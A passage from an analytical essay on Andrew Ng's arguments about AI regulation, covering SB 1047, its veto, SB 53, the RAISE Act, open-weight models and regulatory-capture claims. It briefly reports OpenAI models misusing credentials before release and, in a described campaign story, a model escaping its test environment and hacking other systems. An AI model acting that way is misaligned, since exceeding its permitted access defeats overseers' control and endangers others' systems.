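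Ng's motor analogy works less well for risks that come from the model itself. Unlike a motor, a model can plan a bombing or give instructions, and it can misuse credentials before it is released, as the OpenAI models did. A law on medical or lending products would not have applied to those unreleased models.

Rules on applications also depend on users obeying them. A hospital that buys diagnostic software could lose its license for breaking the rules, but that threat wouldn't deter a terrorist who downloads a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that a government can't enforce limits on use once people have a dangerous system. The developer may therefore be the last one able to prevent the harm.

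Governments already regulate some general-purpose goods for this reason. Several restrict the sale of ammonium nitrate, which is mostly used as fertilizer, because people can make explosives from it. They don't restrict electric motors the same way, because a motor contributes much less to a bomb. The useful question about a model is therefore how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The words "materially enable" in SB 1047 were meant to capture this.

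Application rules are still useful. Cullen O'Keefe, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. Wiener took a similar view, telling Goldman that other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination and that "You can't do everything in one bill." Ng's principle is a sensible default for loans and medical devices, but he has not shown that it works for a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

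### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. One criticism in his veto message closely resembles Ng's. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The law professor Mark Lemley made a similar complaint in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, calling the safeguards overkill for an AI designed to write poetry. But a model that costs over $100 million does more than write poetry, and it may also be able to write malware.

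Newsom's other main criticism was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill's narrow focus could give the public a false sense of security. Fixing that problem would mean regulating more models, which runs against Ng's position. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be justified.

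Ng celebrated the veto in a letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, that began "We won!" He quoted Newsom's complaint that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but left out the governor's support for safety rules. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said the veto message faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough.

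### Later laws

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose rules for frontier models. Wiener's next bill came out of that process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York, Texas and the European Union also passed laws that test Ng's distinction between models and their uses.

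| Law | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
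| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Companies that make or use AI, and state agencies | Do not build or use AI to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate intentionally; agencies must tell people when they are dealing with AI | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties generally above 10^25 operations | Document the model and summarize its training data; test the most powerful models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | August 2025 |

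SB 53 regulates models, but it drops the parts of SB 1047 that Ng attacked most. It has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks and no required shutdown switch. Large developers mainly have to disclose their safety plans and follow them. In his letter on the veto, Ng had praised a research roadmap that called for more transparency about AI models. SB 53 shows that a state can regulate models without making their developers liable for everything other people do with them.

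Ng discussed the other three laws in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (July 2025). He wrote that New York's bill, as legislators had passed it in June, put "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements" on developers and would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, so his criticism applies less well to the law as it stands.

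Ng preferred the Texas act because legislators had removed provisions like those in SB 1047 and concentrated on particular uses. The act comes closest to his principle, but it depends heavily on intent, so it would do little about a company that carelessly released a dangerous model without wanting anyone to misuse it.

Ng wrote that EU regulators had realized many of the AI Act's protections were unhelpful and had relaxed some. But the act's rules for general-purpose models still took effect a few weeks later. The act regulates both models and applications, including credit-scoring software. Its training-compute threshold for imposing heavier duties on models is a tenth of SB 1047's.

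### A moratorium and federal preemption

Ng's July 2025 letter was mainly about a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it from President Trump's budget bill, which disappointed Ng. He argued that lobbyists are most successful at getting anti-competitive rules passed while a technology is new and poorly understood, and that a pause would give regulators time to learn and spare companies a patchwork of state laws. He conceded that ten years was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested that a two-year pause on only the worst proposals might have had a better chance of passing.

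Ng's own example of Texas weakens the case for a moratorium on state AI laws. Texas legislators learned about AI while writing a law, and by his account they improved it without a moratorium. A broad pause could also have blocked state rules on uses that he wants governments to regulate. If Congress passes nothing in the meantime, a pause on state laws leaves the largest developers with few binding safety duties. Bengio cited gridlock in Congress as a reason for California to act, though he would have preferred a federal law.

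In March 2026 Ng supported a White House proposal for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. As he described it in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, states would keep control of zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI, but could not limit AI development. This is close to his distinction between regulating a technology and regulating its applications. He argued that one badly designed state law could hold back AI across the country, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

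That is a serious argument for a national standard, and SB 1047 had a clause yielding to conflicting federal law. It is a weaker argument for overriding state safety rules before Congress has passed any of its own. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar enough that a large developer could probably use much of the same safety plan for both.

The White House's proposal to preempt state AI laws does not override them, and neither does Trump's December 2025 executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Developers have to comply with the state laws unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down. In 2026 Wiener and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, asked frontier companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development, with independent checks. Wiener's office said such an agreement would not replace state or federal action.

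## Whether safety rules protect large companies and harm open models

Ng often says that safety rules help the biggest AI companies and hurt the open models that compete with them. His argument combines three claims: that companies spread fear to win such rules, that duties on developers fall hardest on open-weight releases, and that open release makes everyone safer. Each claim needs its own evidence. In particular, the motives behind a rule don't show what its effects will be, since a company can lobby for a good rule out of self-interest and a sincere campaigner can propose one that would wipe out open models.

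### Who gains from fear

In October 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large tech companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of human extinction from AI. According to Business Insider, he said lobbyists were using that fear as a weapon and that licensing AI could crush innovation. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023. A few weeks after the interview, Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that he was urging governments at two international meetings not to outlaw or stifle open source.

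Ng is accusing these companies of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. A rule can protect them even if it applies equally to everyone. For example, a license that cost $5 million a year would take less than 0.01% of the revenue of a company that brings in $65 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

Ng also blames groups other than companies. He told the Senate that non-profits "create phantoms" to raise money for fighting them, and that individuals gain visibility and speaker fees. In his Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he added entrepreneurs who use danger to excite investors, and people who could sell compliance services once a law passed. He also described a process that involves no dishonesty, in which someone gives a mild warning, gets praise for it, gives a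 stronger one and then feels bound to stay consistent. That may well happen, but the same pressure to stay consistent could also affect Ng, who has publicly dismissed the danger since 2015.

In March 2026, Ng wrote about groups that test which messages alarm people. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he cited a large study by an unnamed UK group. He wrote that it found warnings of extinction had largely failed, while warnings about warfare, the environment, jobs and children worked better. The closest published match is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). It tested messages about weapons of mass destruction rather than conventional warfare, and none about the environment, so Ng may have meant a different study.

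Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages on six themes and surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about extinction ranked last. The researchers recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to build public demand for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

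Ng objects to this tactic, and his complaint is fair if campaigners exaggerate those everyday harms. But the researchers say plainly that they think the extinction risk is real. They advise people to talk less about their biggest fear because the public doesn't respond to it, which is nearly the opposite of inventing a threat. The result also makes extinction an odd message for anyone who mainly wants public support, although donors may respond differently.

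The campaigning has since grown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups recruiting online video makers to warn about rogue AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with both conservatives and liberals in focus groups that July and August. It began with jobs and children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Ng had written of the extinction argument in March that "our community beat it back". By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

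### Who backed SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that could have held back their open competitors. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it.

Meta's opposition fits Ng's account, because Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights. OpenAI's opposition is harder to explain. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models, which is what Ng was worried about. A year later the company fought a bill that required no license. Perhaps OpenAI wanted federal rules that it could influence more easily. But if both supporting and opposing regulation count as evidence of capture, no position a company takes could count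 against the theory.

The richest tech companies have also been the least likely to warn about extinction. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, later called the idea overhyped. The warnings came mostly from specialist labs, and some of their founders held these views before they had a market to protect. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He sounded more optimistic as the company grew.

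In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton offered himself to Ng as a counterexample because he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Fortune (2026) counted Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. The count included a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, since someone who signs a letter keeps the job and any shares. Some people who share Ng's doubts about the danger disagree with him about the motive. The computer scientist Cal Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale but attributes the labs' behavior to "ideological commitments".

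### The 2026 calls to slow down

David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, has made Ng's charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei was using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily meet (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a revenue or spending threshold. He also said he wanted to "leave room for open-weights models".

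Kahn mostly took Amodei's side. He granted that restaurant chains find regulations easier to meet than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has over 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is somewhat weak because thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant, while only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so losing even one or two of them would matter.

In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. Wang (2026), in *Tuesday's Tips*, noted that the call clashed with fears of losing a race to China. In November Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI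 Rules in 2027*. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

The waiting period would be a strange way to protect a leading company, because it would delay the leader most while competitors with weaker models could keep going. The power to block training is more worrying, because officials might rely on advice from the leading labs or take longer to approve a newcomer. Antitrust lawyers are also ordinarily suspicious when competitors agree to slow down together, because none of them falls behind the others and all of them save money.

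Ng's best evidence about Anthropic's motives is the company's restriction on using its Claude Fable 5 model to build competing language models, which he complained about in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter. At first Anthropic secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research. After a backlash it began to tell them, but it still withheld the model's latest capabilities from AI researchers. Ng accepted the limits on hacking and bioweapons but thought this one had more to do with competition. He compared it to Microsoft forbidding customers to write rival software with its tools.

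Anthropic has a safety reason for the restriction, because it thinks AI development is moving too fast, and a commercial one, because it wants to sell more Claude. The US government then required a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, to use Fable 5, and the company disabled the model worldwide. Ng opposed the license requirement but suggested that Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was. The requirement, which was temporary, fits the capture theory less well because it fell on the company that had given the warnings.

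Ng has his own interests, through his start-ups and his seat on Amazon's board. He wrote in 2024 that motives are hard to guess and that substantive arguments should matter most. That is the right standard for his claims as well as Amodei's. A company's financial interest is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but we can't tell from it whether a model is dangerous or what a law would do.

### Why duties weigh more on open models

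Suppose a law requires developers to take steps to prevent serious misuse of a model. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban those who misuse it. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can add new ones the same day. In an emergency, it can turn the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their copies, so it may learn of an incident only from the news. It can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards away. It may not earn much, because other companies can host the model and keep the revenue. If the law holds the developer responsible for what happens after release, its safest choices are to publish a weaker model or not to publish one.

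The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made much of the same case to the bill's authors in 2024, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He argued that shutdown and reporting duties would most burden open-source developers without the resources of large corporations. He added that if developers were liable for general-purpose tools, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. He also feared that the bill would reduce safety, since outside researchers learn a great deal from models they can inspect.

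Lawmakers have responded to the objection about compliance costs by setting high thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, so they put little burden on a small team that fine-tunes a model. The thresholds do less to protect the supply of open models, because such teams depend on much larger companies to publish the weights. If Amazon decides that releasing its next model is too risky, a start-up's exemption will not help it get the weights.

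The more basic reply is that an open model can't be recalled once it is released, so a mistake with one is permanent. A duty to prevent catastrophes burdens open releases more partly because they are harder to make safe, which isn't unfair in itself. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI #179 Part 2*, arguing that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides.

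He is right about a guarantee that broad, but few open-source developers need one. A legislature can require tests before release, including tests on a copy with its safeguards removed, without demanding an impossible shutdown switch. It can also limit the duties to cases where someone has control. Mowshowitz describes one such bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in 2026. It covers models that a company hosts, so it doesn't apply to downloaded weights.

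*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that open-source developers won changes of this kind in recent California debates by showing lawmakers where a draft wrongly assumed that one company controlled a product from start to finish. Slater adds that this took technical and legal expertise, which many open-source projects lack. Ng's worry is more convincing here than when he talks about motives, because a legislator who has never thought about open weights can harm them by accident.

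### What developers did after SB 53

Some companies became less open around the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Meta gave up open weights for its new flagship model that April, according to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Says Engineers Should Be PMs, Meta Drops Open Weights* (2026), a summary of an issue of The Batch. Alibaba has kept the weights of its best Qwen models private since late 2025, though it still publishes smaller ones. Others became more open, as Amazon did with Ergo in December.

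None of this shows that SB 53 drove anyone to close a model. Alibaba began closing models before the law took effect, and The Batch attributed the change to a wish for revenue. Meta's founder said in July 2025, two months before the governor signed the bill, that the company would be careful about what it open-sourced. Ergo doesn't prove that safety laws are harmless, either. A company could easily meet SB 53's disclosure duties and still stop publishing weights if it faced the kind of liability in SB 1047, which no US state has imposed.

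In 2026, the more immediate threat to open models came from national security policy. The White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its open model Kimi K3 on the outputs of a stronger model, Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation. Officials also considered restricting Chinese open models. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that further measures could ban open source, intentionally or not.

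Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations responded with a public letter in favor of open weights. The letter argued that the government should punish theft directly instead of restricting a whole class of models, according to peteridah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*. OpenAI and Google later signed, but Anthropic did not. Large companies are evidently not united against open models. Those that support them may have commercial reasons. Mowshowitz points out that free models increase demand for what companies like Nvidia sell.

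Ng also worries that China is winning users around the world with open models while American companies mostly sell closed ones, as Gardels reports in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. The Fable 5 episode gave other countries another reason to want models that nobody can switch off. Kahn notes that by August the British government was studying what losing access to American models would cost.

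### Whether openness favors defenders

In his 2023 Senate statement, Ng argued that when flaws in software become easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender". Anyone can read open-source code, so people find and fix its flaws quickly. He expected open-sourcing AI to make it safer too. He made one exception, for a well-equipped attacker facing a weaker defender, such as a foreign government attacking a regional bank.

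A language model is harder to correct than open-source software, where a programmer can read a faulty line and fix it. Nobody can look through a model's weights and find the one that makes it explain how to build a bomb. Open weights still let researchers test a model in ways that a closed service prevents. They also let a hospital or a bank use the model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company.

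Anthropic's Mythos model led Ng to pay more attention to his exception. It was so good at finding software flaws that in April 2026 the company restricted it to selected organizations, which could use it to secure their systems. The White House then issued an executive order that stepped up cyber defense and set up a voluntary system for labs to share frontier models with the government. In his mid-2026 letter in The Batch, Ng called the order "a reasonable compromise", though "a close call". He wrote that making flaws easier to find would "eventually" be good for everyone, but that there was "a legitimate risk" of attackers exploiting them before defenders caught up.

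He still thought governments would usually do better with no regulation than with too much. He cited US states that require hundreds of hours of training before someone can braid hair for money. But by supporting the order, he accepted a measure that applied to models before anyone had built a particular application with them. This was easier for him to accept because the sharing was voluntary and the danger was specific.

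Figures from later in 2026 support his concern about the transition. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported over 100,000 new software flaws by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which works out to about 1,400 exploited flaws, roughly twice as many as the same share would have produced in 2025.

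Repairs have lagged behind discoveries in some cases. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%, though the true rate may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the list. Still, finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone has time to write a fix and users install it, and an attacker needs just one unrepaired system.

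These numbers suggest how to release a powerful open-weight model, though they don't measure what such models have done. If there are too few people to make repairs, giving everyone a Mythos-class model at once would help attackers immediately and defenders more slowly. Restricted access gives the maintainers of important software a head start, but it leaves out the regional bank, which may have no way to get on the list. Ng's wish to "minimize the window" for attackers would be compatible with letting defenders use such a model first and publishing its weights once the most serious flaws had been fixed.
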